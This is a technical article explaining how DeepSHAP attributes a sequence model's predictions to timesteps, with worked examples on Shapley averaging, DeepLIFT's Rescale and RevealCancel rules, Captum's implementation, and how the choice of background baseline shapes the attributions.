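# DeepSHAP for deep neural networks, and how far its timestep attributions for sequence models can be trusted

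## What it means to attribute a prediction to timesteps

DeepSHAP explains single predictions of a deep neural network. For one input and one output, it gives each part of the input a number, called an attribution, for how much that part contributed to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced DeepSHAP as a fast approximation to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. DeepSHAP combines that rule with DeepLIFT, an existing procedure that passes contributions backward through a network layer by layer.

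A sequence model is a network that takes ordered input, such as a patient's hourly measurements or a bank customer's logins and payments. Each position in the order is a timestep. With T timesteps and D features at each, the input is a table x of T rows and D columns, and the model is a function f that turns the table into an output. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) uses this setup for classifiers and explains the probability of the predicted class. An attribution is a second table of the same shape, in which each entry, or cell, gives the contribution of feature d at timestep t. Two days of hourly readings on ten vital signs make 480 cells, but a doctor who wants to know which hour set off the alarm needs 48 numbers, so someone has to decide how to get one number per hour from the cells.

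### Averaging over orders

Credit for a prediction is hard to divide among inputs because the effect of one can depend on the others. Suppose a fraud model reads only two timesteps. Its output is 0.2 when neither is present, 0.3 with timestep 1 alone, 0.6 with timestep 2 alone, and 0.9 with both. Timestep 1 raises the output by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.3 if it is added after timestep 2. Nothing about the model favours either order, so the Shapley value averages the two increases and credits timestep 1 with 0.2.

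| Order of arrival | Timestep 1 adds | Timestep 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two averages sum to 0.7, which is exactly the distance from 0.2 to 0.9.

For n inputs, write v(S) for the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The Shapley value of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

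where N is the set of all inputs. The bracket is what i adds to the inputs already there. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two timesteps both fractions are 1/2, which gives back the table.

Lundberg and Lee justify using the Shapley value by three properties. Local accuracy, more commonly called additivity, means that the attributions plus the model's output with all inputs absent equal the prediction. Missingness means that an absent input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other inputs are present, that input's attribution does not decrease. They show that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one term per input, only the Shapley value has all three properties.

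That theorem is limited because it takes v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the properties hold for v and need not carry over to the model f. There are several ways to build v from f, and the theorem gives a separate unique answer for each.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of players grows. The n! orders pass through only 2ⁿ different subsets, but the formula needs the model's output on every one. Two timesteps took four evaluations. Twenty would take about a million, and the 480 cells of the hospital example would take far too many to run. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, faced this problem with a recurrent network for detecting bank fraud. Their method adapts KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from the model's outputs on many partly masked inputs.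 In a sample of 1,000 flagged sequences, the median length was about 139 events, so even with whole events as the players there were some 2¹³⁹ subsets. Their budget of 32,000 sampled subsets covered roughly 10⁻³⁶ percent of these. Only a tenth of the sequences were short enough to evaluate every subset.

Some models allow exact Shapley values to be computed without the enumeration. In a linear model whose absent inputs take their average values, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact computation is intractable for several kinds of neural network, including recurrent networks with ReLU activations (units that output zero for any negative input). This means that no algorithm can finish in time polynomial in the size of the problem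 unless widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false. The result holds even in the simplest case, where one fixed reference input supplies every absent value. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) finds an exception for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. For these networks, the computation is efficient if both width and sparsity are fixed, but limiting depth alone does not help.

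So anyone who wants Shapley values for a realistic sequence model has to approximate them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) reports that the computation DeepSHAP needs grows with the size of the network and the number of reference inputs, with no exponential term. But its estimates are biased, meaning they contain an error that more computation does not remove.

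### What stands in for an absent timestep

The fraud model example left out that most networks expect a full table and cannot run with a timestep missing. Some can take a shorter sequence, and *Play Fair* (2020), a method for video models, uses this to compute Shapley values for the elements of a sequence by dropping the absent ones and keeping the rest in order. DeepSHAP keeps the table at full size, so the absent timesteps have to be filled with other values. Three ways of filling them are common.

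Baseline Shapley values take the absent entries from one reference input b, the baseline:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, b_{\bar S})$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the entries that keep their real values, and $b_{\bar S}$ for the remaining entries, which are set to their baseline values. Bento and colleagues use a baseline in which every event has the average feature values of the training data. An entry that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, however much the model depends on it, because replacing it changes nothing.

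Marginal Shapley values replace the single baseline by a collection of them, the background set B, usually a sample of real inputs:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} f(x_S;\, b_{\bar S})$$

This is the same as computing baseline Shapley values for every member of B and averaging the results. Some authors call these values interventional.

Conditional Shapley values fill the gaps only with values that are plausible given what is present:

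$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\,]$$

If the ten o'clock heart rate is 140, the conditional version draws the absent eleven o'clock reading from patients whose rate was 140 an hour earlier, while the marginal version draws it from any patient. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the conditional version, then assumed that features are independent to make the computation practical, which turns it into the marginal version. Chen and colleagues classify DeepSHAP as a biased estimator of marginal Shapley values.

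Neighbouring timesteps tend to be correlated, so for sequences this choice can change the attributions completely. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, with its two variables treated as timesteps, the model outputs the square of the value at timestep 2 and doesn't use timestep 1. Nearly all the data are the pairs (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. Very rarely the pair is (5, 5), and the output is 25. For that pair, the conditional version gives both timesteps equal credit. A 5 at either timestep implies a 5 at the other, so whichever timestep is added first raises the expected output to 25, and adding the other changes nothing. The increase of 22.5 is split evenly, and timestep 1 gets 11.25 even though the model doesn't use it. The baseline and marginal versions both give it zero.

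This probably makes the marginal version the obvious choice for debugging, but to find out what a network does, it feeds the network sequences that could not occur. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) illustrates the problem with an example in which the value at timestep 2 is always δ times the value at timestep 1. One model outputs βx₂, and another outputs βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The two models always agree on real sequences, because x₂ − δx₁ is then zero. Yet KernelSHAP gives timestep 1 an average score of 0.00 for the first model and 0.20 for the second.

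The preprint counts the 0.20 as a failure and says attributions should depend only on the model's behaviour over realistic data, with zero for any input that adds no information once the others are known. Conditional Shapley values do not meet this criterion, reasonable as it is. In this example they would give timestep 1 half the credit, by the same reasoning that produced the 11.25. Taken literally, the criterion would also give timestep 2 zero, because each value determines the other. A reader who cares about the formula inside the network can just as well defend the 0.20, since x₁ appears in that formula. The example shows that "what the model uses" has no single meaning when timesteps depend on each other. DeepSHAP estimates the marginal version of Shapley values, which assigns credit according to the formula.

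### From cells to timesteps

DeepSHAP returns a number for each cell, and the usual way to score a timestep is to add up its row. This preserves additivity, so the T timestep scores still add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the background set. But positive and negative values in a row can cancel. For example, if a high heart rate at 10:00 raises a risk score by 0.4 and a normal oxygen level at the same hour lowers it by 0.4, the signed sum for 10:00 is 0 and the hour looks irrelevant. Adding absolute values instead gives 0.8, which may make it the most important hour of the day.

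Both sums are valid. The signed sum measures the hour's net effect on the prediction, and the absolute sum measures the total size of the attributions within that hour, ignoring their signs. The absolute sum loses additivity and direction, so it can't be used to tell whether an hour raised or lowered the risk.

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, found the cancelling problem in a network that forecasts grocery sales. When he summed gradient-based SHAP scores within groups of inputs, the promotion group could total almost zero for an item that was nearly always on promotion, as if promotions had no effect on the forecast. He therefore reveals whole groups one after another and records how far the forecast moves each time. This avoids cancellation between separately estimated cell scores, but he reveals the groups in one fixed order. In the fraud example,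 this amounts to reporting a single row of the table, either 0.1 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.4, depending on the order chosen.

Alternatively, each timestep can be treated as a single player, so that all its features appear and disappear together, as Bento and colleagues do for their event scores. This reduces the number of subsets from 2^(T·D) to 2^T, but it does not in general give the same numbers as adding up the cells' attributions. Suppose a model multiplies three cells, two at timestep 1 and one at timestep 2, where all three equal 1 and the baseline is 0. The product is 1 only if every cell is present, so each cell gets 1/3 and the row sum for timestep 1 is 2/3. With timesteps as players, both are needed for the product to be 1, so each gets 1/2. A comparison between DeepSHAP's row sums and these timestep scores would therefore show a gap even if both computations were exact.

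### Three questions about reliability

The question "Is this attribution right?" can mean at least three things, and a test that answers it in one sense may provide very little evidence about the others.

One way to judge a DeepSHAP attribution is to measure how close it is to the Shapley value it approximates, for the same model, background set and players. This difference can be computed exactly, at least for inputs small enough to enumerate. Repeating the DeepSHAP calculation won't reveal the error. Chen and colleagues note that DeepSHAP has no sampling variance, so with a fixed background set it will return the same biased number every time.

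It can be a question about whether timesteps with high attributions have a large effect on this network's output and those with low attributions a small one. This is usually called faithfulness, and it does not depend on what a human expert would expect to matter. An accurate Shapley estimate is not necessarily faithful. The 11.25 above was an exact conditional Shapley value for a timestep the model never reads. Conversely, a rough estimate can be wrong for every timestep and still rank them correctly.

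The question can also be whether the attributions pick out the timesteps that determined the true label. Researchers often test this on synthetic sequences, where they wrote the rule that sets the label and so know which timesteps matter. Jang and colleagues object that nothing guarantees a trained model relies on those timesteps.

An accurate model could ignore a timestep that helps determine the label. Suppose a rule labels a sequence of 100 readings positive when readings 5 and 95 are both high. Reading 95 is high half the time and reading 5 is high 95 percent of the time, independently. A network that uses only reading 95 is wrong only when that reading is high and reading 5 is low, which happens in 2.5 percent of sequences, so its accuracy is 97.5 percent. A recurrent network could well learn to do this, since such networks, as Bento and colleagues remark, seldom retain information from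 the distant past. For this network, the faithful attribution to reading 5 is zero. A benchmark that checks attributions against the rule would count that zero as an error and favor a method that wrongly gave reading 5 credit.

In a real application such as the sales forecaster, the inputs a network relies on can also differ from the causes of the outcome. Holidays cause some of the largest short-term swings in grocery sales, but the network receives only the last 90 days of data, and Kechyn concludes that it cannot capture their effect. Even a perfectly faithful attribution for a forecast in a holiday week would spread the credit over ordinary recent days. Kechyn makes the same distinction for promotions. A large attribution to the promotion signal means that the network relies on it, but not necessarily that promotions increase sales.

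## How DeepSHAP passes contributions back through a network

For each baseline, DeepSHAP compares a run of the network on the real sequence with a run on the baseline, and computes every attribution from the differences between them. It never runs the network on the mixed inputs, part real and part baseline, that define an exact Shapley value. This shortcut makes it fast but also causes its errors.

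DeepLIFT turns these differences into attributions. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017).

### The steps for one baseline

A small example network reads one feature at two timesteps, with value a at timestep 1 and b at timestep 2, and outputs y = ReLU(2a + b − 1). The real sequence is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). A forward pass on each gives two values for every unit, including the sum z = 2a + b − 1 inside the ReLU.

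| Unit | Real sequence | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| y | 2 | 0 | 2 |

DeepLIFT then works backward from the output and finds a multiplier for each connection. The multiplier is the contribution of an input's change to an output's change, divided by the input's change:

$$m_{\Delta x\,\Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x\,\Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

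Here Δx is the difference between the two runs at some unit x, Δt is the difference at a later unit t, and C is the part of Δt that DeepLIFT attributes to Δx. A multiplier is like a gradient, but it measures the slope over the whole distance from the baseline value to the real value.

Each kind of layer has its own rule for C. In a linear layer, t = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the output changes by exactly Σ wᵢΔxᵢ, so input i contributes wᵢΔxᵢ and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. The constant c is the same in both runs and gets no credit. An activation function f, such as ReLU, tanh or sigmoid, has a single input, so that input has to account for the entire change in the output. This gives the Rescale rule:

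$$m_{\Delta x\,\Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{f(x) - f(x^0)}{x - x^0}$$

where x⁰ is the unit's value in the baseline run. In the example, the ReLU's multiplier is 2/3.

A chain rule joins the layers. If inputs xᵢ feed units yⱼ, and those feed the output t, then

$$m_{\Delta x_i\,\Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i\,\Delta y_j}\; m_{\Delta y_j\,\Delta t}$$

This amounts to multiplying the multipliers along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products. In the example each reading has only one path, so the multiplier of a is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and that of b is 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. The last step multiplies each input's multiplier by that input's difference. Both differences are 1, so timestep 1 gets 1.33 and timestep 2 gets 0.67.

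These two numbers sum to 2, the full change in the output. The same holds in any network where each layer's contributions add up to that layer's change:

$$\sum_i \Delta x_i \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i\,\Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j\,\Delta t} = \sum_j \Delta y_j\, m_{\Delta y_j\,\Delta t} = \Delta t$$

The proof requires only that each rule be additive in its own layer. A poor rule can meet this requirement as easily as a good one, so additivity is weak evidence that the attributions are right.

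*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation, except that Δy/Δx replaces each activation function's gradient. A single backward pass therefore scores every cell of the input table.

The substitution matters most where a unit has stopped responding to its inputs. Suppose an alarm computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) from two readings, a and b, so its output is 1 whenever a + b is at least 1. When both readings are 1, the gradient is zero for both, and lowering either one to 0 doesn't change the output. Lowering both to 0 reduces the output to 0. With a baseline of 0 for both readings, DeepLIFT gives each one 0.5, which is also the exact Shapley value. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this kind to argue against gradients and against removing inputs one at a time. They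 also consider ReLU(x − 10) when x is barely above 10. Multiplying the gradient by the input credits x with slightly more than 10, although the output is almost zero. DeepLIFT, with a baseline of 0, credits x with exactly the output.

The Rescale multiplier is undefined (0/0) when a unit has the same value in both runs. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using the gradient in that case. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch networks, does this whenever the difference falls below a tiny threshold. The choice matters because two large changes can cancel to give a difference of zero. For ReLU(a − b + 1) with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU is 1 in both runs. Using the gradient as the multiplier gives a 1 and b −1, which are the exact Shapley values. A multiplier of zero would give both a and b 0, even though these attributions would also sum to the change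 in output, which is zero.

A user also has to choose which number to explain. Shrikumar and colleagues advise against explaining a probability directly, because it levels off. For example, a sigmoid applied to x₁ + x₂ gives a probability of 0.5 at a baseline of (0, 0). At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, and all of the 0.5 increase is attributed to x₁. At (100, 100) the increase is the same but is split equally between the inputs, so x₁ gets only 0.25 even though it adds twice as much to the sum as before. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the value just before the sigmoid or softmax. For a softmax, they also subtract the input's mean contribution over all classes, since adding the same amount to every class's value leaves the probabilities unchanged.

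### Averaging over the background set

DeepSHAP repeats these steps for every baseline in the background set B and averages the results:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{r \in B} m_i^{(r)}\,(x_i - r_i)$$

Here r denotes a baseline, since b is a reading in the examples. Each baseline needs its own multipliers because the differences throughout the network depend on the baseline.

Lundberg and Lee originally described a version that needs less computation because it uses the average input as the only baseline. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) call this a problem and instead average the attributions computed against each baseline. The two versions agree for linear models but can differ a lot for nonlinear ones. Consider ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2, with a background set of 0 and 2. The attribution is 1 against 0 and 0 against 2, so the average is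 0.5. The average baseline is 1, where the output is 0, so using it alone gives 1. The correct marginal Shapley value is 0.5, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average prediction of 0.5 over the background set. Captum's *DeepLiftShap* uses the corrected version, averaging DeepLIFT attributions over the baselines.

However, averaging does not correct errors in the individual attributions. If DeepLIFT's errors for a timestep go in the same direction against most baselines, the average will be wrong in that direction too.

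### Where the Rescale rule goes wrong

Even in the ReLU example, Rescale ranks the two inputs correctly but gets their contributions wrong. The output of ReLU(2a + b − 1) is 1 with only a present, 0 with only b, and 2 with both. Adding a therefore raises the output by 1 if a comes first and by 2 if it comes second, while adding b raises it by 0 or 1. Averaging over the two orders gives exact Shapley values of 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, compared with 1.33 and 0.67 from Rescale.

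Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which the damage is worse. A network computes the smaller of two readings, as an alarm might if it should sound only when both are high. One way to build this from a ReLU is

$$\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the difference a − b rises from 0 to 2 and so does the ReLU's output, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. The reading a affects the output through two paths. The direct path has a multiplier of 1 and the path through the ReLU has a multiplier of −1, so they cancel and a gets an attribution of 0. The reading b has only one path, with a multiplier of 1, so it gets the whole output of 1.

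The result is additive but badly misleading. Replacing either a or b with its baseline value takes the output from 1 to 0, and the exact Shapley value of each is 0.5. The estimate is inaccurate, and it is also unfaithful because it gives no credit to a timestep without which the output would fall to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues note that other gradient-based methods have the same fault here, including integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

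Their remedy is the RevealCancel rule. It separates the changes arriving at an activation function into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻, then averages the effect of each part over the two possible orders:

$$\Delta y^{+} = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^{+}) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^{-} + \Delta x^{+}) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^{-})\big]$$

$$\Delta y^{-} = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^{-}) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^{+} + \Delta x^{-}) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^{+})\big]$$

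The positive part then has the multiplier Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and the negative part Δy⁻/Δx⁻. In the minimum example, the positive part is 3, from a, and the negative part is −1, from b. Adding 3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, an average of 2.5. Adding −1 does nothing if it comes first and lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, an average of −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from a, so a gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and b gets −(−0.5) = 0.5.

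RevealCancel doesn't change the attributions in the other example, because both readings increase the sum in ReLU(2a + b − 1). They fall into the same part and share one multiplier, as they do with Rescale.

| Network and input | Rescale | RevealCancel | Exact Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2a + b − 1) at (1, 1) | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| min(a, b) at (3, 1) | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

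Shrikumar and colleagues found the same weakness in a trained network. They generated DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted short patterns that bind the protein GATA1 or TAL1. One output had to detect whether both patterns were present. With Rescale at every activation, strong TAL1 patterns were sometimes assigned zero or negative contributions to that output. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer fixed this.

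Using RevealCancel everywhere made the DNA scores noisier than using it on that layer alone and keeping Rescale on the earlier convolutional layers. The proposed explanation is that a convolutional unit that is inactive in both runs may be receiving only noise. Rescale passes nothing back through such a unit, whereas RevealCancel may find a positive and a negative contribution that offset each other and credit both. On handwritten digits, however, using RevealCancel everywhere worked better. When up to 20 percent of an image's pixels were erased to turn one digit into another, selecting them with RevealCancel was more effective than using versions with Rescale on some layers. So neither rule is best for every network, even though RevealCancel is in principle the closer approximation to Shapley values.

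### Why exact parts make an inexact whole

Chen and colleagues (2019) describe DeepLIFT as computing Shapley values for small pieces of the network and passing them backward. In a linear layer, the contributions wᵢΔxᵢ are exact Shapley values. An activation function has one input, whose Shapley value is the whole change in output, so Rescale is exact there too. Rescale becomes approximate when it passes the activation's credit back through the linear layer in proportion to each input's contribution to the sum.

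The ReLU example shows why proportional shares are wrong. The output stays flat as z rises from −1 to 0, then rises by the same amount as z. If b is added first, its entire contribution to z falls in the flat region. If it is added second, all of it reaches the output, so its average multiplier through the ReLU is 0.5. The reading a adds 2 to z, of which half reaches the output if a is added first and all does if a is added second, for an average of 0.75. Rescale applies 2/3 to both because it uses the same ReLU multiplier for every input.

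Rescale in effect replaces every activation function with the straight line through its baseline value and its real value. Its attributions are the exact Shapley values of that straightened network. The straightened network gives the same output as the real one on the two inputs that DeepSHAP runs, but it may be far off on the mixtures of the two that determine the real network's Shapley values. In the minimum example, the straightened network computes just b, so a gets no attribution.

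More computation at each unit can reduce this error. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) divides a unit's inputs into K groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and shares each group's credit proportionally among its inputs. Rescale corresponds to one group and RevealCancel to two. If every input is its own group, the unit's Shapley values are exact, but the computation required grows exponentially with K. How the inputs are grouped also matters. In a toy comparison in the 2019 paper, on a ReLU of four inputs, a modified RevealCancel came much closer to the exact values than Rescale did and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel, without increasing asymptotic complexity.

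Composition is exact if every layer is linear, as the 2021 paper proves. It can also be exact with one hidden layer. The Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of their Shapley values, so if the output layer is linear, the result is exact whenever the attributions for each hidden unit are exact. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes Shallow ShapNets, which use this property and limit each hidden unit to a few inputs so that enumeration takes little computation. These networks have lower predictive accuracy. Rescale is exact for an ordinary hidden unit in narrower circumstances, such as when only one of its inputs differs from the baseline, or when a ReLU stays on the same side of zero for every mixture of real and baseline inputs. RevealCancel is also exact for a unit with one positive and one negative contribution, as in the minimum example.

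With more layers, exact Shapley values at every unit no longer guarantee exact values for the whole network. Suppose a network detects whether three readings a, b and c are all 1 by computing h = ReLU(a + b − 1) and then outputting ReLU(h + c − 1). For the sequence (1, 1, 1) against a baseline of zeros, h and c contribute equally to the output unit, so each gets 0.5. The 0.5 for h is then divided equally between a and b, which leaves them with 0.25 each. Both divisions are exact for their own unit, but the exact Shapley value for the network is 1/3 for each reading. This is because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the last of the three readings is changed from 0 to 1, and each reading is last in a third of the possible orders. DeepSHAP gives a different result because its calculation at the output unit treats h as one player, although h depends on two readings.

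In a sequence model, this error can look like a preference for recent timesteps. If we extend the pattern to ten timesteps, so that each new reading is combined with the result of all the earlier ones, DeepSHAP gives the last reading 0.5 and the first 1/512, or about 0.002, while the exact value is 0.1 for each. A trained recurrent network won't necessarily behave like this chain, but it combines timesteps in the same nested way. Shrikumar and colleagues list how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks as an open question.

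The attributions also depend on how the network is built. In the three-reading example, a single unit, ReLU(a + b + c − 2), gives the same output as the two-layer version for all readings between 0 and 1. Rescale correctly gives each reading 1/3 for the single unit, but its attributions for the two-layer version are different. Exact baseline or marginal Shapley values would be the same for both, provided the real and baseline inputs lie within that range, because they depend only on the outputs.

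### What the 2017 description promises and what a library does

Lundberg and Lee wrote that DeepLIFT's rules were intuitive but heuristic. They said DeepSHAP would avoid heuristic choices by deriving the multipliers from the Shapley values of each component. For an activation function with one input, this derivation gives DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, so most of a network's nonlinearities are handled as before. DeepSHAP still requires a choice of where to divide the network into components. Separating a linear layer from its activation gives Rescale, while treating the two as one component is more accurate but takes more computation. Lundberg and Lee also describe the last step of their derivation as a linear approximation.

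"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" describes a method that differs from the original DeepLIFT for components with several inputs, such as the maximum. The paper tested this case by asking 52 people to divide money among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The group received $5 because the highest score was 5. The most common division matched the exact Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0.

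According to Captum's *DeepLift* documentation, the implementation supports only the Rescale rule, and RevealCancel will come in later releases. Captum also doesn't implement the full treatment of maxima described in 2017. For a maximum over a list, its code assigns the credit to the positions that hold the maximum in the real and baseline runs. With a baseline of zeros, the man with 5 correct answers would get all $5.

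For a minimum or maximum of exactly two values, Captum uses a different rule that averages over both orders and is therefore exact for that operation. The explanation of the minimum network therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the minimum. Calling PyTorch's minimum function gives the two readings 0.5 each, while writing a − ReLU(a − b) gives them 0 and 1. Products, softmax and matrix multiplication need further rules, which matter mainly in recurrent and attention layers.

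Captum's DeepSHAP output is more accurately described as DeepLIFT attributions, mostly from the Rescale rule, averaged over a background set. Someone who has read the 2017 paper could easily suppose that the output consists of Shapley values combined without heuristics.

### Chains of different models

The argument for additivity also holds when the pieces are whole models instead of layers of a neural network. In a 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues use this to explain a series of models in which the output of one is an input to the next. Each model needs only an attribution method that is additive for that model, so the series can include models that have no useful gradients. They use DeepLIFT with Rescale for neural networks, exact Shapley values for linear models, and TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for decision trees.

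Suppose a bank attributes 0.3 of its model's output to a customer's fraud score, which is 0.8 for this customer and 0.2 for the baseline. The multiplier is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If the company that produces the score attributes 0.4 of the 0.6 difference to a login and 0.2 to a payment, the login contributes 0.2 to the bank's output and the payment contributes 0.1. The bank and the company have to use the same baselines and exchange attributions, but neither has to show the other its model.

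Chen and colleagues simulated such an arrangement using home-equity loan data. A tree model for fraud scores and a neural network for credit scores fed a second tree model, which predicted repayment. For each attribution method, they replaced the five features it ranked highest, out of 22, and measured how much the prediction changed. DeepSHAP was competitive with the best methods that treat the whole pipeline as a black box, and several orders of magnitude faster. The test supports DeepSHAP's ranking of the top features, but it does not measure how close its attributions are to exact Shapley values.

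One experiment in the 2019 paper applied DeepSHAP, with 20 baselines, to a chain in which an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, fed its outputs to a tree model. The experimenters hid all 60 features, then revealed them in order of attribution. DeepSHAP's ordering restored the model's accuracy slightly better than the orderings from KernelSHAP and another sampling method, and the experimenters suspect that sampling noise made those two worse. But the data were simulated, and the label was a weighted sum of features plus a little noise. The models probably didn't need strong nonlinearities to fit it, so this was an easy case for a method that replaces curves with straight lines.

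The journal version, *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, calls the method G-DeepSHAP. It acknowledges that the method does not guarantee implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. It recommends the method for debugging and for finding patterns that deserve further study, and suggests that high-stakes decisions may call for exact methods or interpretable models. Credit scoring, its main example of separately owned models, is arguably such a decision, but the paper argues that neither alternative is feasible when several companies keep their models private.

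## The background samples each timestep is compared with

A DeepSHAP attribution explains why the output for one sequence differs from the outputs for the baselines, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what the baselines are. Suppose a model multiplies two readings, f(a, b) = ab, and the input is (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1 only when both readings take their actual values, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the output also rises from 0 to 1, but a is the same in the baseline and the input, so b gets a Shapley value of 1 and a gets 0.

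| Background | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Every row sums to 1, so additivity gives no reason to prefer one over another.

In the second row, a gets exactly zero because it equals its baseline value, although the output would fall to 0 if a did.

This can easily happen with yes/no features. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, forecast electricity load and point out that if the baseline is an ordinary day, the holiday feature gets zero attribution on every ordinary day. Their model, which can drop inputs and so needs no baseline, raised some December forecasts because a weekday was not a holiday, an effect that a non-holiday baseline would have hidden. The model had apparently learned to predict low demand in December.

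Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in an image classifier. Dark pixels received very little attribution with an all-black baseline, even where they looked important, but a large share when the baselines were 1,000 random training images. A varied background makes attributions of exactly zero rare because an input seldom matches the corresponding value in every baseline.

Even for a linear model, the attributions depend on the background. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) compares an all-zero background with 100 points drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 10, and gets very different attributions. For example, an input of 3 with a coefficient of 2 gets an attribution of 2 × 3 = 6 with the all-zero background and about 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 with the uniform one, whose mean is about 5.

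### What the common choices compare

| Background | The attributions explain the difference from |
|---|---|
| Zeros | the output for an all-zero sequence |
| Mean | the output for an average sequence |
| Padding | the output for an empty sequence |
| Training samples | the average output in that population |
| Samples of another class | the average output for that class |
| Shuffled copies | the average output for the same values in other orders |

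The meaning of a zero depends on whether the data have been standardized. In raw hospital data, a heart rate of zero means cardiac arrest. Standardization subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so zero then represents the mean, and the first two rows of the table are the same.

Zeros aren't necessarily neutral for the model either. In the ECML PKDD 2025 paper *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim trained the time-series classifier ROCKET on each of 49 two-class datasets, then ran it on all-zero input. For 42 of the datasets, it gave one class a probability above 0.95. In those cases, attributions against zeros would explain how the model's output differs from an already confident prediction.

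An average sequence may not resemble any real one. If patients' heart rates peak at different hours, the hour-by-hour average is nearly flat. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) checked how much this matters for nine forecasting models with 24 timesteps of input. They replaced the mean with real samples and measured how far the attributions' centre of gravity moved in time. The largest shift was 1.4 timesteps and the median was 0.3. These small shifts are less reassuring than they seem, because most of the attribution profiles were nearly flat, and the centre of a flat profile can stay near the middle while individual timesteps change a lot. The attributions were also for the forecast's error rather than the forecast itself.

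Padding is the fixed value that fills unused positions when a model accepts sequences of different lengths. Those positions get zero attribution when the baseline is also padding, but they can get large attributions when the baseline is a set of full-length training samples. The large attributions measure the effect of the sequence being short. For long documents, *Shapley in Context* (2026) calls an empty input the natural baseline, but suggests using a firm's report from an earlier year to explain how its risks have changed. A hospital could similarly compare a patient's data from one day with data from the day before.

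When the background comes from training samples, the user must choose which population to draw them from. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for industrial anomaly detection, uses a sample representative of typical operation. Chen and colleagues explained one model's prediction of a 74-year-old man's 15-year mortality against two backgrounds. Against the general population, age and sex had large attributions. Against other older men, the effect of sex disappeared, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more because older people are generally less active. They recommend grouping baselines by meaningful features that people cannot change, such as age and sex.

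*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) picks background samples that closely resemble the anomaly. This keeps the comparison within a relevant context, but whatever the anomaly shares with those samples gets little attribution. If the samples are anomalies of the same kind, the explanation could omit the cause of the alarm.

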